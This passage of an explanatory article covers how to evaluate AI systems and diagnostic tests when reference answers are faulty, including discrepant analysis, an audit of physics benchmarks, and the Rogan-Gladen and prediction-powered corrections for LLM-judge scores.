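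Two other tests on the 27 clear images found a small benefit from the system (p = 0.037 and 0.046), so the panel's results don't prove that it was useless. The higher accuracy on these images can also be misleading, because the panel judged that 21 of the 27 showed arthritis. A student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%, about the same as the students without AI help.

The three treatments also don't cover every possibility, because the 23 images could be a mixture of healthy and arthritic. The repository labels 14 of them healthy and nine arthritic, and the measured benefit was larger with those labels than when all 23 were counted as healthy or all as arthritic. An evaluator who wants the full range should therefore work out which label for each image would make the effect largest and which would make it smallest.

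The scoring of the doubtful images also changed what kind of mistake the students seemed to make. When those images were left out or counted as arthritis, the system had missed arthritis every time the students accepted a wrong answer from it. When the images were counted as healthy, 247 of 354 such mistakes were false alarms. A hospital that read only one of these analyses might train its staff to guard against the wrong error.

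The panel is not clearly a better reference than the repository. Its members agreed poorly before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on healthy versus arthritis, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. Some images with identical sets of individual grades received different final grades. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository did, which might mean that it was stricter or that the repository had missed disease. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the result was unstable across two expert references, not that the panel corrected the repository.

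Leaving out indeterminate cases can be reasonable, but the evaluator should report how many there were and how the scores changed when those cases were handled differently. Here they made up 46% of the test, and they are probably the images on which a doctor would most want help.

### When several answers are acceptable

An indeterminate case may have two good answers rather than none. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in tests of language models that judge other systems' outputs. Evaluators usually ask people to choose one rating for each item, then combine the choices into a reference answer and measure how often the judge agrees with it. But the rating instructions may have several sensible interpretations, and people and language models may choose between them differently.

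Suppose 100 chatbot replies need a rating of "offensive" or "not offensive". The rating is clear for 60 of them, while either rating is acceptable for the other 40. Human raters who must pick one tend to be cautious, so the key says "offensive" for all 40. Two judges then rate the same replies:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 60 | 45 |
| Rating given to the other 40 | Not offensive | Offensive |
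| Agreement with the key | 60% | 85% |
| Acceptable ratings | 100% | 85% |

An evaluator who relied on the key would choose Judge 2, although it makes all the real mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for a response set, meaning every rating they consider acceptable. The evaluator can then give credit for any rating in the set. In their experiments, the usual method of forcing raters to choose a single rating often selected worse judges than response sets did.

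Raters who tick every option can make a test too easy, just as a wide reference range can. In the example, a judge that rated replies at random would get all 40 of the unclear ones right and about half of the other 60, for a score of 70%. The evaluator should also report the score on the 60 clear replies, where Judge 1 gets 100%, Judge 2 gets 75% and random ratings get 50%. Sometimes the difference between two acceptable ratings matters in practice, for example when a company deletes every reply rated "offensive". The company then has to decide which rating it wants and write that into the instructions before labeling starts.

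## Re-checking answers where the system and the reference disagree

An evaluator who has only a few hours of experts' time must choose which reference answers to re-check. The obvious ones to start with are those that differ from the system's answers. If a question has only one correct answer, at least one of the two must be wrong, and experts can correct the reference if it is wrong. But corrections limited to these cases can never lower the system's score, so the score can rise even if the corrections are worthless.

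### Who is wrong when they disagree

Suppose the reference is wrong on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the system on 5%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the reference alone is wrong on 95 and the system alone on 45. They disagree on these 140 questions, and the reference is at fault in 68% of them. If $e$ is the reference's error rate and $s$ is the system's, the reference is at fault in this share of disagreements:

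$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + s(1-e)} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 68\%$$

The share grows as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Disagreements in 1,000 questions | Reference at fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 340 | 70 | 21% |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 108 | 99 | 92% |

The reference has 100 wrong answers in every row. Experts who check a weak system's disagreements with the reference spend most of their time confirming the system's mistakes. With a strong system, they find nearly all the wrong reference answers in about a third as many checks.

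The share of disagreements in which the reference is wrong also depends on the stratum. In the convoy example, System A was wrong on 10% of cases everywhere, while the reference was wrong on 30% of the high-stakes cases and 2% of the routine ones. A and the reference disagree on about 17 high-stakes cases, and the reference is wrong in 79% of them. They disagree on about 110 routine cases, and the reference is wrong in only 16% of those. Experts with time for 17 checks would find 13 or 14 wrong references if they checked the high-stakes disagreements, but only about three if they checked routine ones.

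Re-checking disagreements can't find errors that the system and the reference share. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, each time giving the same wrong answer as the reference. The reference is also wrong on 50 other questions, which the system answers correctly. The experts re-check only these 50 disagreements and correct the reference, which leaves the 50 shared errors in the key. The system then scores 100%, although its true score is 95%.

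### A coin toss that improves the results

Researchers who evaluate medical tests argued about this problem in the 1990s. They often compared a new test with an established but imperfect one, then used a third test on patients whose first two results disagreed. They called this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers not to recalculate a test's performance this way. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition:

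| New test | Established test | People | Have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests disagree about nine people. A third test that is always right would agree with the new test in eight of these cases. Researchers who use discrepant analysis change the established test's result in those eight cases and leave the results for the other 211 people unchanged.

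The FDA points out that even a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. On average, a coin would side with the new test for 2.5 of the five people in the second row and two of the four in the third. The test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without it whom it clears. After the coin tosses, they appear to be:

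$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{42.5}{42.5 + 2} = 95.5\% \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{173}{173 + 2.5} = 98.6\%$$

| How researchers settle the nine disagreements | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| They leave them as they are | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| They toss a coin | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| They use a perfect third test | 97.8% | 100% |
| True values | 86.3% | 99.4% |

Re-checking the disagreements with a coin toss raises both figures, even though the toss contains no information about the patients, because a re-check can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even the perfect third test moves the estimated sensitivity further from the truth. Both original tests missed six people with the condition, and nobody retested them because the tests agreed.

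The new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements and the established test in one, so the new test has seven more correct results among the 220 people and is more accurate overall. But the disagreements don't show how accurate either test is, because the tests could both be wrong about half of the 211 people on whom they agreed.

Researchers still use this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes an investigation of 62 discrepant results, 34 of which remained unresolved, and then reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%". It is safer to publish the findings of such an investigation without using them to recalculate the test's performance, as *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does.

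### The defence, the reply and the remedy

Leaving a faulty reference uncorrected can also bias results by making a test look worse than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity is 98% but would appear to be only 67.1%. Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that its upward bias might roughly cancel such downward biases. They also claimed that it usually gave less biased estimates of specificity than a plain comparison with culture, the older method of growing bacteria from a sample. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed that claim and called discrepant analysis biased and unscientific.

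In the FDA's example, using a perfect third test to re-check the disagreements brings the estimated specificity to within 0.6 points of the truth instead of 2.2, as the defenders would expect. But it leaves the estimated sensitivity 11.5 points away instead of 4.6. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither the original estimate nor the resolved one is always closer to the truth. Which one is closer depends partly on how often both tests are wrong together, and researchers can't find that out without checking some of the cases where the tests agree.

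Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend a random sample of agreements as well. In their invented example, researchers run two tests on 3,000 specimens and check 200 from each combination of results with a perfect third test:

| New test | Established test | Specimens | Diseased, out of 200 checked | Estimated number diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
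| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detected an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%. The original comparison gave 90%, and correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. With 800 checks, the margin of error was about 1.4 points. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that researchers would have needed about 1,450 checks for the same precision without the established test's results as a guide.

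The FDA also accepts a design in which researchers check every disagreement and a random sample of agreements. They must then weight the results, because each agreement they check represents many that they don't check. An evaluator can use the same kind of sample to correct an AI system's score. Both designs need a third test that researchers can trust. According to the FDA, repeating either of the original tests doesn't provide any useful information about performance.

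### An audit of six physics benchmarks

AI researchers now re-check disagreements too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks because leading models' low scores didn't match physicists' accounts of using the models. Most of the team worked at Yale University, and others worked at the trading firm Jump Trading, which helped fund the research. Faculty members and graduate researchers checked questions in their own subfields.

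Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, contain exercises that range from undergraduate to Physics Olympiad level and beyond. Experts wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt has research-level challenges from many areas of physics.

The auditors sorted the errors into three types. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is faulty. One PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance or timing data, and its reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. In a grader error, the grading program rejects a correct answer. PHYBench's program gave no marks for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, an equal expression. All other errors are model errors.

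| Benchmark | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | – | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | – | 5 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and only 6% were model errors. The team couldn't count grader errors for the last two benchmarks because it had no original marks for individual questions.

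The team removed the faulty questions from the first four benchmarks. In the other two, it repaired questions where it could. It then tested the models again, using a language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference. Most of these scores are averages over four attempts, in percent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
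| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

Ansari and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks had greatly understated how well models solve clearly stated physics problems. They don't claim that the models can do physics research. The AI agents they set to work on several open problems in theoretical physics didn't fully solve any.

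### How much of the rise could come from selection

For the first four benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. On HLE-Physics, that run gave the model up to five attempts at each of 202 questions and stopped at the first accepted answer. The model failed 98 questions. The team later dropped 86 of these and kept the other 12, along with all 104 questions the model had passed, which left 116.

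Dropping questions that a model fails raises its score even if its answers don't change. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol got 47.3% of the 202 questions right on an average attempt, or about 95. If all 95 were among the 116 questions that remained after the audit, its score would rise to 82%. The reported score was 78.7%, or about 91 correct answers. The model therefore had slightly fewer accepted answers after the audit, and dropping questions could by itself explain the whole rise in its score.

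The same calculation gives very different results for the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Highest score from dropping questions alone | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
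| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 62% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 42% | 87.5% |

Selection could explain the rises on UGPhysics and HLE-Physics but very little of the rises on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where grading was the main problem.

The higher HLE-Physics score could still be right. If the 86 questions were faulty, they should never have counted against the model. Ansari and colleagues say that in many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the key was wrong. It is also plausible that this many questions were faulty, given how many Zhai and colleagues had to repair in the full exam. But the result depends heavily on the auditors' verdicts. If 10 of the 86 questions were sound and the model couldn't answer them, its score would be about 72%, and if 20 were sound, about 67%.

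Those verdicts came from physics PhD students who could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI system, both of which could have influenced them. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions and gave different verdicts on 24. In 13 of these cases, one blamed the benchmark and the other the model. A third review settled each disagreement. The other 14 questions had only one reviewer.

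Auditing only the questions one model failed may also have favoured that model over the others. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3 after the audit. On CMT-Benchmark, where the auditors checked every question, its lead shrank from 7.5 points to 2. Chance could explain changes of this size, but auditing the questions that any model failed would have been fairer.

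CMT-Benchmark offers much better evidence that faulty questions had lowered the scores. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions, 29 after repairs, and used the same grading method before and after. Dropping one question could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by only about a point, but the score rose by 26. The auditors were also told to outline their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. However, only one expert reviewed each question, and clarifying a question can also make it easier. The repair to one question about magnetism specified that the system was one-dimensional, added a missing condition, and changed the correct answer from two of the four options to three.

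On CritPt, most of the rise in score came before the auditors repaired any questions. They couldn't see the official reference answers, so they worked out their own for 56 challenges. With the original questions and these new references, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6%. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised its score by only another 5 points. The early rise may be due to poor official answers or grading, or to mistakes that the new references share with the model, since the auditors could use AI tools. Anthropic also obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its newer model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on that version. This supports the high score, although the two sets of corrections and the grading differed.

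### Letting models flag and people decide

Models can suggest which reference answers to check without helping to decide the final answer. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used this design for a test of whether a system can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, such as the bank of a river or a bank that lends money. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, much as statistical checks for faulty keys do. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed each flagged item independently, and an answer needed two of their three votes, a rule the team had set in advance. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no valid answer.

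The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected test, and the top three families of models scored too close together to separate. The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items, with a kappa of 0.54. When the team merged closely related meanings, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from distinctions that even professionals can't draw reliably, and a third vote can't establish a correct answer in those cases.

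Philippov and colleagues also tested models' corrections without asking more experts. They had leading models relabel the training data of three older systems, then retrained those systems without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points on tests that the models had not relabelled. If the new labels had been worse than the old ones, the scores should have fallen.

Philippov and colleagues mention an earlier project that used models' disagreements to choose which examples people should re-check in TACRED, another language benchmark. That project also included a control sample, a safeguard that discrepant analysis lacks.

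Independent review works less well when experts can't easily find the answer. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes DeepFact, a project on checking claims in research reports written by AI systems. A single claim may combine evidence from several papers. PhD-level specialists checked claims in their own fields, and the researchers hid some claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right.

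The researchers then tried a protocol they call audit-then-score. When their AI fact checker disagrees with the benchmark, it has to submit evidence and a written argument. An auditor compares this with the argument for the existing answer and changes the benchmark if the challenge is stronger. The researchers score the fact checker only after this audit. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%.

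This looks a lot like discrepant analysis, because the system under test helps decide which answers change. The hidden claims make the process more trustworthy because they show that the auditors' decisions made the benchmark more accurate, which random decisions would not have done. They also show that about 9% of the answers may still be wrong, if the hidden claims were about as hard as the rest.

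The final scores warrant more caution. The fact checker reached 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 69.1% for an earlier deep-research system and 58.5% for the best traditional fact checker. If only one system can challenge the reference answers, the auditors will correct the errors that lowered its score but may leave those that lowered its rivals' scores. A fair comparison would allow every system to challenge the reference answers.

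### When nobody can settle who is right

A physicist can usually work out the correct answer to a disputed question, but nobody can calculate which of two research proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had language models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, and two of the models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

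The models may be poor judges of research, or the labels may be wrong, so that better models lose marks when they notice what the experts missed. The 77% figure limits the second explanation. If it is how often two equally good experts agree, and their errors are independent, each expert is right about 87% of the time. A model that was right 95% of the time would then match about 83% of one expert's labels. Scattered mistakes in the labels therefore can't reduce a good judge's score to 50%; the experts would have to share many mistakes, perhaps because they all favour a fashionable method.

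With only 92 pairs, luck also affects the scores. A model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, so even the best model's original result is at the edge of that range. A score a few points below 50% is not evidence of anything unusual. But if a model scored far below 50% on many more pairs, guessing could not explain it. The model would have to be picking proposals with features that the experts mark down, such as greater length or ambition.

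Several checks could help to separate these explanations:

- Run the old and new models with the same instructions, and show each pair in both orders. If the gap between them disappears, it came from the set-up.
- See whether the newer models contradict the experts on the same pairs. Guesses would be scattered, while a shared preference would show up on the same pairs, whether it was right or wrong.
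- Ask new experts to judge those pairs without seeing the labels or the models' choices. If they side with the models, the original labels are suspect.
- Carry out both proposals in a few pairs. This is slow and expensive, and a good project can fail through bad luck, but the result depends less on anyone's taste.

Until someone has done this, the score measures agreement with a group of experts, and evaluators should call it that. Under a similar FDA rule, manufacturers of medical tests should report "agreement" and avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity if the comparison method isn't good enough to serve as the standard.

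### Rules for a fair re-check

Reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the system and which from the reference. If they can solve a question themselves, they should do so before seeing either answer. On harder tasks like DeepFact's, they may need to read the arguments for both answers, but the evaluator can remove the names and randomize the order. The evaluator should also mix in some cases with known answers to measure how often the reviewers are right.

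Before anyone looks at a disputed case, the evaluator should write down how many reviewers must agree to change an answer, when to repair a question and when to drop it, and what to do if the reviewers can't decide. Without rules set in advance, reviewers can easily demand more evidence to keep an answer than to change it. The evaluator should report the original scores next to the corrected ones, so that readers can see how much the re-check changed them.

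A re-check should include some answers where the system and the reference agree, especially in the strata where errors matter most. System B in the convoy example agreed with every reference, so it had no disagreements to review. If experts checked 20 of its 50 high-stakes answers at random, they would expect to find about six wrong. Even if experts check 30 agreements and find no errors, the error rate among the rest could still be almost 10%.

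Finally, the evaluator should rescore every system against the same corrected key, and the corrections should come from every system's disagreements. Suppose a new system, F, is as accurate as A but makes its mistakes independently of A and the reference. On the 50 high-stakes cases, with experts who are always right, the average scores would be:

| System | Original key | Key corrected where A disagreed | Key corrected where A or F disagreed | True score |
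|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 93% | 90.3% | 90% |
| F | 66% | 87.6% | 90.3% | 90% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 70.3% | 70% |

If experts check only A's disagreements, A appears more than 5 points better than F, although the two are equally accurate. The wrong references that remain match A's wrong answers, so A is marked correct on those questions, and F is usually marked wrong for a correct answer. Checking F's disagreements as well removes nearly all of these errors and brings all three scores close to their true values.

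## Correcting a score with a small set of trusted answers

Trusted answers for a random sample of cases can reveal the errors that a system and its reference share, which re-checking only their disagreements would miss. A trusted answer comes from a better and more expensive method than the reference, such as a biopsy instead of a scan, or a visit to a district instead of a news report. Evaluators can usually afford only a few trusted answers, so they use them to correct the score on the whole test.

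### Dividing out the grading errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the older of the two main corrections in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other systems' answers. The correction also applies to a faulty answer key.

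For grading, sensitivity is the share of truly right answers that the grader marks right, and specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong. The observed score consists of deserved and undeserved marks:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true score gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

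In the convoy example, 30% of the high-stakes references are wrong. For a system whose errors are independent of the reference's, sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0.7. System A, which has independent errors, scored 66%, and System B, which copies every reference, scored 100%:

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.66 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.7 - 1} = 90\% \qquad \text{B: } \frac{1 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.7 - 1} = 175\%$$

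A's corrected score is exactly its true score. B's is impossible, because the figure of 0.7 doesn't apply to B. The reference marks all of B's answers right, including the wrong ones, so its real sensitivity for B is 1 and its specificity is 0. The denominator is then zero, and the formula has no solution. (Ferro's correction for noisy weather observations gave the same 90% and 175%, because in this case the two formulas are equivalent.)

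A corrected score above 100% shows that the system and the reference share errors, but this warning is easy to miss. On the routine cases, where only 2% of the references are wrong, B's corrected score is 102%, which an evaluator might put down to chance. If a system copies only some of the wrong references, its corrected score can stay below 100% and give no warning. Suppose a system repeats 9 of the 15 wrong high-stakes references and gets 10 of the other 35 cases wrong. It matches 34 references, so its observed score is 68% and its corrected score is 95%, although its true score is 62%.

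The formula also multiplies any error in the observed score by 2.5, because it divides by 0.4. With 50 cases, chance shifts A's observed score by about 7 points in either direction, so it shifts the corrected score by about 17, even if the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

### Adding the average correction

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. It has four steps:

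1. Score the system against the reference on all cases.
2. Choose some cases at random and obtain trusted answers for them.
3. Subtract the observed mark from the trusted mark in each checked case. The result is +1 for a lost mark, −1 for an undeserved one and 0 otherwise.
4. Add the average of these corrections to the observed score.

If the evaluator checks 20 of B's high-stakes answers, about six will turn out to have received undeserved marks. The average correction is −30 points, which lowers B's score from 100% to its true 70%. For A, the 20 checks would find on average 5.4 lost marks and 0.6 undeserved ones, a correction of +24 points, which raises its score from 66% to 90%. With such a small sample, the number of wrong references among B's 20 would usually vary by chance between three and nine, so B's corrected score could be from 55% to 85%.

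The method works for both systems because it measures how often the marks are wrong for each one. The checks must be chosen at random within each stratum, not only from disagreements.

PPI++ is a refinement that adjusts how much weight the unchecked cases get:

$$\text{corrected score} = \bar{y}_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,(\bar{r}_{\text{all}} - \bar{r}_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $\bar{y}_{\text{checked}}$ is the average trusted mark in the checked cases, while $\bar{r}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{checked}}$ are the average observed marks in all cases and in the checked ones. The term in brackets shows whether the system happened to score unusually well or badly on the checked cases. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, while setting it to 0 ignores the references and uses only the trusted answers. The best $\lambda$ is the covariance between trusted and observed marks divided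 by the variance of the observed marks. For System A, that is 0.84 in the routine cases but only 0.16 in the high-stakes ones.

These weights have a large effect on cost. If each stratum had a very large number of cases, estimating A's true score to within 5 points would take about this many checks:

| Method | Routine cases | High-stakes cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted answers alone | 138 | 138 |
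| PPI | 30 | 372 |
| PPI++ | 26 | 129 |

Accurate references eliminate most of the checking, but references that are wrong 30% of the time eliminate almost none of it. At that error rate, ordinary PPI does much worse than ignoring the references, because it gives full weight to their errors.

### Whether a cheap grader saves any checking

Studies of language-model judges have found the same pattern. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and system. They then compared using human labels to measure the judge's error rates for a Rogan-Gladen correction with using them to grade a random sample of answers directly. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on a second benchmark that included images.

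A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5 while providing no information.

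Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats direct human grading. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even when the system being evaluated is right half the time, which is the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

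PPI usually gives a narrower interval than Rogan-Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than PPI in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any standard method can be. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using 10% of the votes as trusted answers. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But the 40 to 50 trusted votes in each sample would have given an interval of about 25 points on their own, so the judges seem to have added very little.

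Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the trusted answers come from a different set of cases than the test. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In an old set of checked cases, where the system was right 75% of the time, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out and the average correction is zero. In a new test, the system is right only 50% of the time, and the judge scores it at 60%. PPI adds the old correction of zero and leaves the score at 60%. Rogan-Gladen gives $(0.6 - 0.3)/0.6$, which is the true 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that Rogan-Gladen stays correct when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. PPI doesn't have this problem if the evaluator draws the checked cases at random from the test itself.

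### How to spend 100 checks

Suppose the evaluator of the convoy test hasn't checked any references yet, has a rough idea of the error rates from a similar dataset, and can check only 100 references. A random sample of 100 from the 1,000 cases would include only about five of the high-stakes ones.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, derived the best way to divide the checks:

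$$\text{checks in a stratum} \propto \text{weight of the stratum} \times \text{spread of its corrections}$$

The spread is the standard deviation of the corrections from step 3. If nearly all of them are 0, a few checks are enough to estimate the average. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) extends it from strata to single cases. For System A, it gives:

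| Stratum | Total weight | Spread of corrections | Weight × spread | Share of 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 0.14 | 133 | 21 |
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 0.49 | 492 | 79 |

There are only 50 high-stakes cases, so the evaluator should check them all and use the other 50 checks on routine ones. The margin of error for A's weighted score is then about 2 points, compared with about 21 points if the evaluator had checked five high-stakes cases and 95 routine ones. Without the stakes weights, the rule would assign only 16 checks to the high-stakes cases.

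System B's figures lead to almost the same split, and a trusted answer to a question corrects every system's mark on that question. The evaluator can therefore use the same 100 checks for both systems.

The margin of 2 points depends on how many wrong references turn up among the 50 routine checks. On average there will be one, but more than a third of the time there will be none. The measured spread is then zero, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for that stratum, even though the true share of wrong references could be as high as about 6%.

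Evaluators who don't know the spreads in advance can estimate them with a small pilot. Choi and colleagues check ten cases in each stratum, then add half a right answer and half a wrong one to each stratum's counts so that none appears free of variation. They use the results to divide the remaining checks among the strata. Averaging the pilot with the later checks would bias the score, because a stratum whose ten pilot answers all happened to be right would get few further checks to correct the overestimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this by using the pilot results only for the pilot cases and estimating the rest of each stratum from the later checks.

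*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well, but the judge's own confidence is not good evidence of this and is a poor substitute for a pilot. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested a confidence-based split on 19 question-answering systems. Compared with sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, the split's effect on expected squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut one stratum's checks from 25 to five because the judge was almost certain that every answer there was right, but people accepted only 77% of the answers in that stratum.

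Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method. The evaluator groups the answers by the judge's score, checks the same share of each group, and averages the human marks, weighted by group size. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. But with 100 checks on one dataset, five groups for each type of task worked better than ten, which left 30 of the 40 groups with only two checks each. For the convoy test, the evaluator would still need to check a larger share of the high-stakes cases than of the others, since Liu and colleagues counted every answer equally.

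### Why two systems shouldn't share a correction

People often have to grade each response separately, as with essays or mathematical reasoning. A trusted grade for one model's response then can't be reused for another's, so a fair comparison of two models needs twice as many trusted grades. Evaluators can save money by measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's responses and using those values for every model.

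Fiedler tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro questions. A judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. Fiedler knew the true marks from the answer key, and used a third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and the rest as the test. In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma:

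| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, separate corrections, twice the labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction made Gemma's score, which was already wrong, much less accurate, and the interval around the corrected score excluded the true value. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers and about 60% of its wrong ones, but only 75% of Gemma's right answers. The formula assumed that the judge accepted Gemma's answers at the same rates as Qwen's. At those rates, a model would score as low as Gemma's 69.9% only if about a quarter of its answers were right, so the formula corrected Gemma's score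 to 24.4%.

Fiedler derived a formula for the bias when the error rates come from model B and the score belongs to model A:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A\,\Delta_{\text{sens}} - (1 - \theta_A)\,\Delta_{\text{spec}}}{J_B}$$

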